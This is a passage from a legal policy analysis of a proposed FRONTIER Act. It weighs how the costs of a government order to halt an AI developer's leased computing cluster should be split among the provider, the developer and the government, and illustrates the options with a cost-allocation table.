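Congress could also give the provider an express right to challenge the order without losing its protection. The hearing in the FRONTIER Act is open only to the developer. Such a right could be useful, since Yahoo fought an order in the surveillance court in 2007 even though the law would have protected it if it had complied. Most providers would probably leave the challenge to the developer. The provider's right would matter most if the government kept the order secret from the developer, and in that case the court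 should also appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the order.

The exclusive claim against the government is the best of these replies, because the developer has the most to gain from a challenge. The claim would also make officials more careful if the money came from their agency's budget. Judgments against the United States normally come out of a general fund, but agencies must repay that fund when they lose disputes with their contractors. Applying the same rule here might make an agency hesitate in a real emergency, so Congress could limit repayment to orders that a court sets aside.

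### The running example under each rule

Suppose the provider followed the order exactly, the developer had paid its fees in advance, and the lease excludes claims for lost revenue. Suppose also that the provider saved $10 million in electricity while the cluster was idle.

| Rule | Provider bears | Developer bears | Government bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 707, if Title I authorised the order | 0 or 100 | 530 or 430 | 0 |
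| IEEPA, if a foreigner had an interest in the property | 0 or 100 | 530 or 430 | 0 |
| No shield, common-law excuse succeeds | 0 or 100 | 530 or 430 | 0 |
| No shield, common-law excuse fails | 130 | 400 | 0 |
| Drafted clause, order justified | 0 | 520 | 0 |
| Drafted clause, order set aside | 0 | 400 | 120 |

In the first three rows, the contract determines who bears the $100 million in fees. The existing shields therefore produce the same result as a successful common-law excuse, and they are worth having because that excuse might fail.

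Under the drafted clause, the government pays the provider $90 million, the fees minus the saved electricity costs, whether or not the order was justified. If it was justified, the developer repays that sum and bears its own $430 million of losses. If a court sets the order aside, the government pays another $30 million for the repeated computation.

The developer would still bear its $400 million in lost revenue after an unlawful order. Congress could cover lost profit, which was at most $150 million in the earlier example. That would raise the government's bill to $270 million, and the parties would spend much of the case arguing over what the developer would have earned.
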